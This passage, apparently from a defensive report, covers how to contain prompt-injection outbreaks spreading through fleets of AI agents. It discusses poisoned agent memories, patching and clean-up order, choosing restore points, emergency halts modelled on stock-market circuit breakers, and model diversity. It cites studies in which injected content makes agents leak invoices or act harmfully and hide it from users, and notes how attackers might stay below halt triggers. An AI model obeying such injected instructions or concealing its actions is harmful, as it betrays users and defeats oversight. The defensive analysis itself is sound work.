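The handover experiments by Wu and colleagues in effect test rotation, because one model had begun the unsafe work and others continued it. Replacing the most susceptible model, Qwen3.8-27B, with the least susceptible, GLM-5.3-Flash, would have reduced the problem by more than half, but many agents would still have carried on with the old plan.

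New instructions have a similar weakness. *From Storage to Steering* (2026), which studies attacks on agents' memories, describes a relapse in which a user corrects the agent in the chat, but the bad memory stays in storage and steers a later task when the agent retrieves it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of poisoned memories, gives the example of an email that makes an agent leak one invoice. If the agent saves the email's instruction as a user preference, it may leak every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context.

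Models rarely detect risks planted in their memories. *AgentCanary* (2026) planted such risks before giving agents ordinary tasks, and most of the models it tested were vulnerable. Many seemed to trust anything they retrieved from memory.

The choice of memory system also affects how often malicious content causes harm. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases and went on to cause the harmful result in 50.3%. Changing only the memory system moved the 50.3% figure by up to 16 percentage points. An operator comparing replacement models should therefore test each one with the memory system it will actually use.

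Some traces are harder to find than files. A server that runs a model often caches the results of earlier calculations to avoid repeating them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of open-weight models in which these cached results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Whoever runs the server can easily clear these caches, but an operator who only rewinds the chat would miss them.

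### Cleaning in an order that prevents reinfection

The order that avoids reinfection is to stop contact between agents, patch them, clean or restore their memories, and then reconnect them.

Suppose a tenth of a fleet is compromised, each agent reads ten messages an hour from other agents, and a message from a compromised agent compromises its reader 5% of the time. If an operator cleans an agent but leaves it connected and unpatched, the agent has a 34% chance of being compromised again within eight hours. A patch that blocks 93.6% of otherwise successful attempts lowers that chance to 2.5%. Stopping contact between agents before cleaning brings it close to zero and also keeps new copies of the compromise out of the archives being cleaned.

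Patching comes before cleaning because a cleaned agent may encounter the attack again as soon as it opens a shared file. The operator also has to clean shared folders and any messages that piled up while the agents were stopped. Otherwise, reconnecting the agents delivers the attack to all of them at once. It is safer to reconnect a small group first and give it realistic work, so that a relapse affects few agents.

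Memory cleaning is not fully reliable. Chen and colleagues had agents repair their own memories after a general request that did not identify the bad entry. In 56.1% of poisoned cases, the agent removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept every useful memory the test required. The rest failed on one or both counts, so fewer than 44% may have stayed compromised. An operator who knows what the attack looks like could give more specific instructions and should get better results. The memory system again made a large difference, of up to 41 percentage points.

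Searching for suspicious text works badly when the bad memory reads like an ordinary fact. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 poisoned entries, which scores each method on removing them, keeping useful memories and preventing the poison from returning. Content scanners scored 0.036 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of the methods tried, the best was recording where each entry came from, which lets the operator undo particular entries. The same researchers built both the test and the record-keeping system, so others should repeat the comparison. Their scale also gives zero for wiping the memory completely, though a full wipe might be the right choice for an office assistant in the middle of an outbreak.

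Resetting an agent cannot undo an email or a payment, and it can lead the agent to repeat them. An agent restored to a point before a payment has no record of it. If it tries again, it may write a new reference number, and the bank will treat the request as a separate payment, as *ACRFence* (2026) explains. Software usually prevents this by resending the identical request, which the bank can recognise as a repeat, but a language model may word the request differently each time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking what the outside service has recorded before trying again. For a large fleet of agents, that check could take longer than the reset.

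### Choosing a restore point when nobody knows the date

Restoring clean memory requires a copy made before the compromise, but operators often don't know when the compromise happened. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but restoring it loses more work.

The growth of the outbreak helps here. If the number of compromised agents has been doubling steadily, half of them caught the compromise within the last doubling time, and three-quarters within the last two. The share that was already compromised h hours ago, with a doubling time of T hours, is:

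2^(−h/T)

If the number of compromised agents doubles every four hours, 12.5% of those compromised by the time of the stop were already compromised 12 hours earlier, and 1.6% were 24 hours earlier. Copies of those agents from those times would still carry the attack. Restoring 10,000 compromised agents to the day before would therefore leave about 156 compromised, and without a patch, those could grow back to 10,000 in another day. The attack would die out after a limited number of new cases if a patch kept R below one.

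The formula fails if growth was closer to linear, as in the *Share-Borne* experiments, because more of the cases are then old. The formula also gives the time when an agent was compromised, but the poisoned email may have reached the agent's archive earlier. The restored copy would then contain the email, and the agent could retrieve it again.

Waiting doesn't seem to weaken a planted memory much. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), planted memories led undefended agents to take a harmful action 51–61% of the time, after anywhere from zero to eight intervening sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can retrieve an entry written weeks earlier, and that a bad procedure can shape the next procedures the agent learns, so deleting the original entry would leave those later procedures in place.

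Operators can avoid choosing a single date if they began keeping records of each memory's origin before the outbreak. They can restore an old copy, add back what the user has typed since then, and hold anything that came from emails, web pages or other agents for checking. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, lists recovery as the remaining challenge because most systems focus on detecting or blocking unsafe behaviour.

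Without them, an operator's best option is probably to roll back further for agents that could do more damage, and to test a restored copy in isolation. A few clean runs are weak evidence that the copy is safe. A bad memory that affects 60% of relevant tasks would allow five clean runs in a row only 1% of the time, but one that affects 10% would allow them 59% of the time.

### Agents that do not update

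A patch can fail because too few agents have it. Let u be the unpatched share and e the share of otherwise successful attempts that the patch blocks. If agents mix at random:

R = R0 × [u + (1 − u)(1 − e)]

With an R0 of 5 and a patch that blocks 93.6%, R is about 0.79 when 10% of agents are unpatched and about 1.26 when 20% are. The outbreak shrinks only if fewer than 14.5% of agents are unpatched. Even at 10% the decline is slow, and a thousand compromised agents that nobody has cleaned could lead to about 3,700 more cases before the outbreak ends.

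The assumption of random mixing may be too optimistic. People who run the same software often share the same channels, so their unpatched agents may mostly interact with each other. If those agents send more than a fifth of their messages to one another, R within the group is above one, even if nearly all other agents have the patch.

OpenClaw shows how large the unpatched share can be. A serious flaw let a malicious web page take over the agent. The developers fixed it on 29 January 2026, less than 24 hours after the first report, according to Admin By Request, a software vendor. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the flaw's public disclosure to 3 February. On 9 February, the security firm SecurityScorecard published an internet scan that found 78% of exposed copies still running older versions, as HEAL Security reported. Techzine put the number of copies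 open to complete takeover at 12,812.

With 78% of copies unpatched, an R0 of 5 would fall only to about 4. But the scan covered copies whose owners had left them open to the internet, and more careful owners probably update sooner. Counts of OpenClaw copies also vary too much to show whether things improved. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing copies in late March, with over 15,000 directly exploitable, while Zhang and colleagues counted about 40,000 active installations that month.

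Default settings explain some of the delay. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* states that the automatic updater is off unless the user enables it, and that one release channel, extended-stable, never installs updates automatically. In the March 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation, the ordinary channel waited six hours after detecting a release and then spread installation over another 12. An agent updating halfway through those 12 hours would get the fix 12 hours after the release was detected, enough time for an outbreak that doubles every four hours to double three times. Some older plugins also stay pinned to an exact version until the user changes the setting, according to OpenClaw.

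Updating by hand is a lot to ask of these users. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 published security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. One release can fix several flaws, but a user who updates once a month would still lack some fixes most of the time.

The best long-term data are on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year to find exposed copies. For each of five security flaws, they identified the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end. Only 0.43–2.90% had upgraded, and 30–65% had disappeared.

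The overall figures look better because new servers start out with newer software. For one flaw, the share of servers running a version older than the fix fell from 61% to 41% in two months. At that rate, the share would halve in about three and a half months. But for the oldest of the five flaws, the share rose from 7.9% to 9.3% over the year because people kept setting up servers with a version from 2024.

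These servers aren't necessarily agents, and Xu and colleagues chose flaws that still affected many of them. Some owners may have upgraded and moved to a new address. But when a server disappears from a scan, its owner may have just put it behind a firewall. That protects it from strangers on the internet, but an agent using it could still read a poisoned email.

Different kinds of unpatched agent need different measures. If a customer has pinned an old version of a hosted model, the provider can still filter its traffic. Hosting companies could reach some of the open-weight copies that the developer can't. Ten companies accounted for 47% of the Ollama observations, and Xu and colleagues suggest that these companies warn their customers and change unsafe defaults.

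Messaging services could also stop delivering other agents' messages to unpatched agents. In the earlier example with 20% unpatched, R would fall from 1.26 to about 0.26 if the messages didn't arrive by another route. The block would also give owners a reason to update, but the service would need a trustworthy way to check agents' versions.

Even agents that update may stay compromised. When a user switches OpenClaw from one type of installation to another, the updater keeps the agent's state, configuration and credentials. Users want this, but any compromise stored there would also survive the switch.

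### How much testing a fast fix can afford

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes and that more than eight million devices crashed. That is about 100,000 a minute, or 50 times the rate at which Code Red infected machines at its peak.

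CrowdStrike delivered updates in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New versions of its main program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file went through a faster channel for responding to new threats, which had no such stages. An automatic checker should have caught the error but had a bug. The company had also relied on a stress test from March and on earlier updates of the same kind that had caused no trouble.

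Withdrawing the file protected only computers that hadn't yet received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal. An update that disables an agent could do similar damage if the agent can't fetch the correction.

Like that file, new filters and changed instructions for agents are small, quick to send and easy to regard as mere configuration. After the outage, the US and Australian governments advised software makers to put all code and configuration changes through defined phases of testing and release (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2024). CISA's *Safe Software Deployment*, the American page for the same guidance, adds that companies should prepare contingency plans.

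Pressure to skip these phases has grown as AI finds more software flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that some of the resulting patches were causing system failures, and former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) also lists routine updates and other malfunctions among the apparent causes of recent outages, so hurried patches should not be blamed for all of them.

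In a staged release, a small group called a canary gets the update first, and the rest follow in steps if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike promised to use staged releases for its fast channel. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. The hour's delay would have done little harm, because the update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

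In an outbreak that doubles every four hours, the number of compromised agents grows by about 19% each hour. During a rollout with three two-hour stages, the outbreak could grow at most 2.8-fold. With day-long stages, it could double 18 times. Operators therefore need a faster rollout schedule ready for emergencies.

The canary group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. A fault that affects one agent in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 agents. The trial also has to test for it. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A longer trial with the same measurements might still not have revealed the fault.

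How long to test a fix depends on the size of the outbreak. Suppose an untested fix has a 1% chance of disabling an entire fleet of a million agents. Skipping the test would then disable 10,000 agents on average. If 100 agents are compromised and the number doubles every four hours, an hour of testing allows the compromise to spread to about 19 more. With 10,000 compromised, it spreads to about 1,900 more, and with 100,000, to as many as 19,000 more. An operator who starts early can therefore usually test first. A disabled agent may do far less harm than a compromised one, which would make it worth releasing the fix sooner, but an agent that runs a hospital's appointments may do nearly as much harm when it stops.

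## Halting agents until a fix is ready: lessons from stock-market trading halts

An operator can also stop the agents first and test the fix afterwards. A halt prevents new cases while people work on the fix, though it doesn't cure agents that are already compromised. In an outbreak that doubles every four hours, 100 compromised agents become 6,400 during a day of repairs. If nothing passes between agents that day, the number stays at 100.

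Most halts will miss some agents. Suppose a halt reaches a share h of the fleet at random, and halted agents neither send nor read messages. The agents still running can compromise only each other, so the outbreak among them grows at this rate:

r = kp(1 − h) − γ

If no agents recover (γ = 0), halting 90% of the fleet makes the doubling time ten times as long. About 10 of the 100 compromised agents would keep running, and their number would grow to about 15 in a day. This works nearly as well as a complete halt, provided the operator also holds back the messages that pile up for the halted agents.

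Halting a million agents for a day loses 24 million agent-hours of work. If 100 agents are compromised at the start, the halt prevents about 6,300 further cases, with about 3,800 agent-hours lost for each. If 10,000 are compromised at the start, it prevents about 380,000 cases, with about 63 agent-hours lost for each. An operator who catches an outbreak early should therefore usually halt only the agents closest to it.

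Stock exchanges have planned for emergency halts since 1988, and they have good records of what happened when they used them.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025) and regained most of it almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published their findings that September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

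At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

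At 2:45:28, the price dropped 12.75 points, roughly 1%, in about half a second, according to the futures exchange's account in a letter published by the SEC. An automatic rule then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The selling program kept running for about six minutes after the five-second trading pause. Prices rose anyway, because the pause had given automated buyers enough time to come back. Compromised agents would carry on after a pause that short, so a halt for agents has to last until the repair is finished.

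The pause also covered only futures. Individual shares traded elsewhere, and some sold for a penny. According to the US exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), about 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price. Share trading continued because a market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%.

### Knight Capital

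Two years later, one company's trading software ran out of control, and its staff had no procedure for stopping it. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the broker installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that server kept sending orders because it didn't register that customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it made four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

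An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

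Disconnecting the router first would have made that mistake harmless. Halting AI agents before a rollback would likewise limit the damage if a hurried diagnosis is wrong. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem when they let a test run continue after finding the first message board.

A halt triggered by a fall in the whole market would not have helped. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, and ended with about $3.5 billion in long positions and $3.15 billion in short positions, so the effects on a broad index would have partly cancelled out. A fleet-wide average could hide a compromise in the same way if some agents became unusually busy while others stopped working.

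### Price bands and market-wide halts

The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes two kinds of halt that regulators approved after the flash crash and that still apply. One covers single shares. Trades must stay within a band, typically 5%, 10% or 20% either side of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

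The other covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The two 15-minute halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards, and each can happen only once a day.

The exchanges needed several attempts to find these levels. In early 1997 they set the first trigger at a 350-point fall in the Dow, then about 5.4%. By October the market had risen, so 350 points was only 4.5%, and the first halts under the rules came on a day that most people later agreed hadn't justified them. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and raised the first level to 10%, which was too high to halt trading during the flash crash.

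A fixed trigger for agents would become outdated in the same way, and probably faster. If an operator halts a fleet at 1,000 suspicious messages an hour and then doubles the number of agents, false alarms alone could reach the limit. A trigger based on the share of messages or agents that are suspicious avoids this.

### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, the single-share rule halted trading repeatedly, while the market-wide rule was not triggered. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares, for an average of more than three halts per product. Many of the shares these funds held had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth, and five-minute pauses didn't solve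 that problem.

The market-wide rule relied on old data. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study, reports that the official S&P 500 fell by only 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell by 7.8%. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't opened in New York. An agent monitor could make the same error if it continued to count an agent as healthy, based on its last clean result, after the agent's logs stopped arriving.

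In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule stopped the market four times.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt and closed below the trigger level on three of the four days. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group still judged that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, because prices became steadier after trading reopened and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes. That judgement is plausible but hard to test, because after the single-share bands came in, the index fell 7% only on those four days, and there is no similar day without a halt to compare them with. The group's members were also the exchanges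 that run the system, and large investment and trading firms advised them.

There is better evidence that the exchanges could stop trading quickly. They halted more than 9,000 shares and funds on time. They had rehearsed four times a year, and on each of the four days the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. But the Chicago futures exchange had to stop its contracts by hand, about a minute late, and options exchanges cancelled roughly 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts. An operator of agents should also expect some actions to happen after a halt, and may be unable to cancel them.

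### The magnet effect

A planned halt can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. If traders expect trading to stop once the market has fallen 7%, those who want to sell may hurry to do so at 6%, which pushes the fall to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The usual example is China's rule of January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. DW reported that on 7 January the market's fall reached 7% one minute after trading resumed from the first halt. It was the second such closure in a week. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes analysts who thought the levels were too low and too close together. The regulator suspended the rule on 7 January because it had concluded that the rule did more harm than good.

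In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a model market with a halt rule to one without. In the market with the rule, prices swung more widely as they approached the trigger, which made a halt more likely. They also found support for this in market data. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found more mixed evidence in Chinese index futures. When a halt was close, a price fall was no more likely than before and volatility was stable, but sudden jumps became more common, and a jump could trigger the halt.

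Other studies found the opposite. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined limits on individual Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011 and found that trading calmed before prices reached them, especially when prices were falling. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' industry body, found that US traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. The design of the rules may explain some of the disagreement. China's two halt levels were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell at once. The US levels are six or seven points apart.

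Agents can rush to act before a halt only if they see it coming. Traders can watch the index approach the 7% fall that triggers a halt, but an operator can keep the trigger for agents secret. If the operator tightens limits gradually, though, an attacker could instruct agents to act at the first sign of a restriction, and users might push urgent payments through before a rumoured stop. The first restriction should therefore block irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions. Limits on ordinary messages can follow more gradually.

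An attacker who learns the trigger can also stay below it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that basing a market halt on volatility instead of a price level would weaken the magnet effect. The closest equivalent for agents is to base the halt on how fast incidents are increasing as well as how many there are. An attack would then have to spread slowly to avoid a halt, which would give defenders more time.

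### What exchanges have that agents lack

In a stock market, a price fall is both the warning and much of the harm, and everyone can see the same number. There is no agreed measure of how many AI agents are compromised, so an operator has to infer it from signs such as unrequested emails, repeated text or a sudden rise in messages, all of which can have innocent explanations. Market rules can also trigger a halt when prices aren't falling. On 9 April 2025, according to Interactive Brokers, automatic rules paused US index futures several times after news of a pause in tariffs. Share prices were soaring, and the rules react to fast moves in either direction.

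US share trading also passes through a small number of exchanges, which must all obey the same halt, whereas agents run on many companies' servers and on their owners' computers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once agents from several organisations share an environment, no single organisation can reach the whole system. A model provider can stop the agents it hosts but has no authority over those running on other providers' models.

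AI companies could set up a conference call like the exchanges' without waiting for a law. In July 2026, OpenAI didn't learn of Hugging Face's response to the break-in until a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. An agreed contact list and a shared signal to stop accepting messages from specific agents would have helped more than a faster halt at either company.

The last difference is that an agent's work may not be safe to interrupt. A trader who can't sell for 15 minutes may lose money but still owns the shares. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies, and one that schedules ambulances can't stop for long. Stopping the model also doesn't stop programs the agent has already started.

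### Halts for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic halts for markets in which agents trade with each other. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and a burst of newly created tools. The response would start narrow, for example by limiting how often particular fast-moving agents can act, and could widen to a pause on all nonessential activity. Full operation could resume once the operator had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

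*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests similar tiers, triggered when agents' actions become too closely correlated. It also proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. Such a delay could slow a compromise too. If every message between agents waits d hours before delivery and nobody recovers, the early growth rate r is the solution of:

r = kp·e^(−rd)

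A one-hour delay would stretch a ten-minute doubling time to about 34 minutes, but would barely slow an outbreak that doubled every day. The delay doesn't change R, but it lets the operator inspect or delete the waiting messages. For many office tasks, nobody would notice the wait.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested halts in simulated markets with hundreds of language-model agents. One rule stopped an agent from trading after it had lost 3% of a full position. In two price shocks, this stopped the agents before their own sales could deepen the fall. The paper advises against automatically selling a halted agent's position, since many agents selling at once would push the price down. Office agents should likewise stop without trying to undo their recent work, because a whole fleet doing that at once could cause a second failure.

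Another rule, which ran outside the language model, halted the agents when the market moved abnormally. It also produced false alarms.

| Agents | False halts per calm hour, trigger at 3 standard deviations | Trigger at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 400 Gemini agents | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, the lower trigger would halt the DeepSeek agents about four times and the Gemini agents about 16 times. The Gemini agents moved the price more because they bought after falls. An operator who switches models may therefore have to recalibrate the trigger when the team is busiest.

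A separate control made agents check a headline against other sources before trading on it. When a random quarter of the 800 agents lacked this control, a fake headline still crashed the market in 80–100% of runs. This is much worse than the formula for a partial halt would suggest, because the simulated agents all affected one price. They reacted to shared news and did not compromise each other, so the result applies best to agents that share a resource, such as a bank account or a server.

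### False alarms and deliberate triggers

Even a good detector will probably cause more false halts than real ones. Suppose it checks the fleet every hour, gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, and real outbreaks happen once a year. The operator would face about nine false halts for each real one. If each false halt lasted four hours, the fleet would be down for about 35 extra hours a year, or 0.4% of the time. A company might accept that for email assistants but not for agents that run a factory.

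Requiring a second, separate sign before a wide halt would remove most of these false alarms. A narrow halt could still start at the first sign. If confirmation takes 15 minutes and the number of compromised agents doubles every four hours, that number grows by only 4% while staff check. If it doubles every 50 minutes, it grows by 23%, and waiting for confirmation may still be worthwhile.

An attacker might also set off a halt on purpose, to disrupt a company or make its staff stop trusting the alarm. This would be expensive in a stock market, because pushing an index of 500 companies down by 7% would take enormous sales. The exchanges chose that index partly to avoid false halts caused by a brief imbalance in one product. Posting text that looks like a self-replicating prompt takes almost no effort, and on Moltbook a trigger that counted posts with injections would fire all day.

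A wide halt should therefore depend on what agents do, such as sending files that no user requested, and on reports from several teams or customers. An attacker who has actually compromised agents across several teams can still trigger a halt, but in that case the halt is justified.

Limiting the number of halts would create another weakness. The US stock market halts trading for a 7% fall only once a day, which makes sense because prices may need to keep falling. If the same rule applied to agents, an attacker could trigger the day's only halt with a harmless imitation of an attack, then release the real one an hour later.

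### Ending a halt

The table compares the US market-wide rules with one possible design for a fleet of agents.

| Choice | US stock market | A fleet of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | Unrequested actions, confirmed by a second sign before a wide halt |
| Scope | All shares and share options, with futures following | The affected team or channel first, then everything non-essential |
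| Duration | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Until agents are patched and their memories are clean |
| Who lifts it | Each exchange, on a fixed timetable | A named person who has seen the test results |
| What may continue | At some exchanges, entering and cancelling orders | Reading, drafting, and tasks that are dangerous to interrupt |

Trading halts and agent halts differ most in how long they need to last. A market can reopen on a timer because traders use the break to think and find buyers. If agents restart unpatched and with the same memories, a 15-minute halt only delays the outbreak by 15 minutes.

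But a halt with no time limit is hard to maintain. Managers will want their agents back, and finding the cause can take weeks, as it did at OpenAI. A deadline can help if it requires a decision rather than triggering an automatic restart. For example, staff might have to decide every four hours whether to extend the halt, narrow it or begin reopening, and record their reasons. Any on-call engineer should be able to start a halt, since a short, unnecessary one usually does little harm, but ending one should require evidence that the fix works. An agent that shares the halted agents' messages or memory shouldn't take part in that decision, because it may be compromised too.

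After March 2020, US exchanges changed how trading resumes after a halt. Index futures now resume after ten minutes, five minutes before shares, so that traders can see where prices are heading. An operator can get a similar early signal by reconnecting a small group of cleaned agents first, but this trial has to last longer than five minutes. If a relapse typically takes eight hours to show because agents search their archives only that often, a one-hour trial will miss most relapses.

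Tasks that can't stop need a substitute arranged before the emergency. A hospital could block all messages from other agents to its scheduling agent but let it keep proposing appointments, with a person approving each one. At two minutes per approval, one person can handle 30 an hour, so the hospital has to work out in advance how many people it would need.

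## Choosing between one model and several

Operators halt and patch agents after an attack has started, but they choose which models those agents run much earlier. If most agents run the same model, an attack that works on one will probably work on nearly all the others. Running several models might contain an attack, but each model may then need its own fix.

Security experts argued over a similar choice in the 2000s, when almost every desktop computer ran Microsoft Windows.

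### The dispute over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called the dominance of Windows a danger to society. They argued that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same flaws. Spare machines protect against random faults, but not against a worm that can infect them too. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. The report's publisher, a trade association that had warned about Microsoft during the US antitrust case, said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

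Popular software attracts attackers because it offers more victims, and it also makes each attempt to spread an attack more likely to reach a vulnerable machine (Freedom to Tinker, 2004).

In *Risks of Monoculture* (Communications of the ACM, 2004), Mark Stamp accepted most of this but pointed out that each buyer benefits from using what everyone else uses, even if more variety would make the Internet safer. He also noted that computers need shared protocols to communicate, and diversity can't protect against attacks on those protocols. This is a bigger problem for AI agents, because they communicate in ordinary language and can all read an attack written in English.

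In a 2007 column for Communications of the ACM, David Parnas argued that diversity improves reliability only if each part can do the whole job, a failure in one does not make another more likely to fail, the designs differ deeply, and the parts work well together. He doubted that operating systems met these conditions. He wrote that programmers often overlook the same cases, so different programs can fail on the same input.

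Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he observed that the Storm worm had reached only 1–10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still differ in their settings, networks and antivirus programs. He also thought that one system run by experts could be safer than two run by people who knew each less well, and that two systems were "little better than one".

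Agents that run the same model also differ somewhat. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the same attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave different results depending on which company hosted the model. But the researchers kept searching until they found a version that worked more consistently, so these differences delayed the attack but didn't prevent it.

In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008) told the US Air Force that a monoculture makes it easier to prevent attacks on careless settings, because experts can prepare one configuration for everyone. But it makes attacks on software flaws worse, because every machine has the same flaws. They warned that diversity is also risky when machines trust each other, because an attacker can break into the weakest one and use it to reach the rest.

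Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, favoured a monoculture with automatic variation between copies. Windows Vista already did something like this by varying where the operating system sat in memory, so that an exploit written for one arrangement would usually crash on another. An operator could try something similar by wording each agent's standing instructions differently. That might not help much, since each attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* worked with unfamiliar users, tasks and goals without being reworded.

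### How many models it takes

Suppose a fleet has m equally common model families, and its agents contact each other at random. Let ε (epsilon) be the rate at which an attack passes between agents of different families, as a fraction of the rate within a family. If ε is 0, the attack can't cross between families, and if ε is 1, having several families makes no difference.

A compromised agent makes 1/m of its contacts within its own family, where the attack spreads at the full rate. It makes the rest in other families, where the attack spreads at ε times that rate. Adding the two gives:

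R = R0 × (1 + (m − 1)ε)/m

The table shows R for an attack that would have an R0 of 3 in a monoculture.

| ε | 2 families | 4 families | 10 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 1.95 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.65 |

Adding families helps less and less, because R can't fall below R0 × ε. When R0 is 3, stopping the outbreak takes four families if ε is 0.1 and 22 if it is 0.3, and no number of families is enough if ε is a third or more.

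Using two model families can't stop an attack with an R0 above 2, even if the attack never crosses between them. The 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed wouldn't stop it either. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), Geer cites research by Sean Gorman that found conditions worsened sharply once one platform reached 43% of communicating machines. In this simple model, 43% would be the right limit for an R0 of about 2.3, and a more contagious attack would require a lower limit.

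Even when diversity doesn't stop an outbreak, it can give defenders more time. With four families and an ε of 0.5, an outbreak that would have doubled every four hours doubles about every nine. In the earlier example, where at most 1% of a million agents may be compromised, a fix would then have to arrive within about five days instead of 53 hours.

### How easily attacks cross between models

The best recent evidence comes from public competitions to hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from the GPT-5 family. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it from the user. The researchers then tried the successful attacks on the other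 models.

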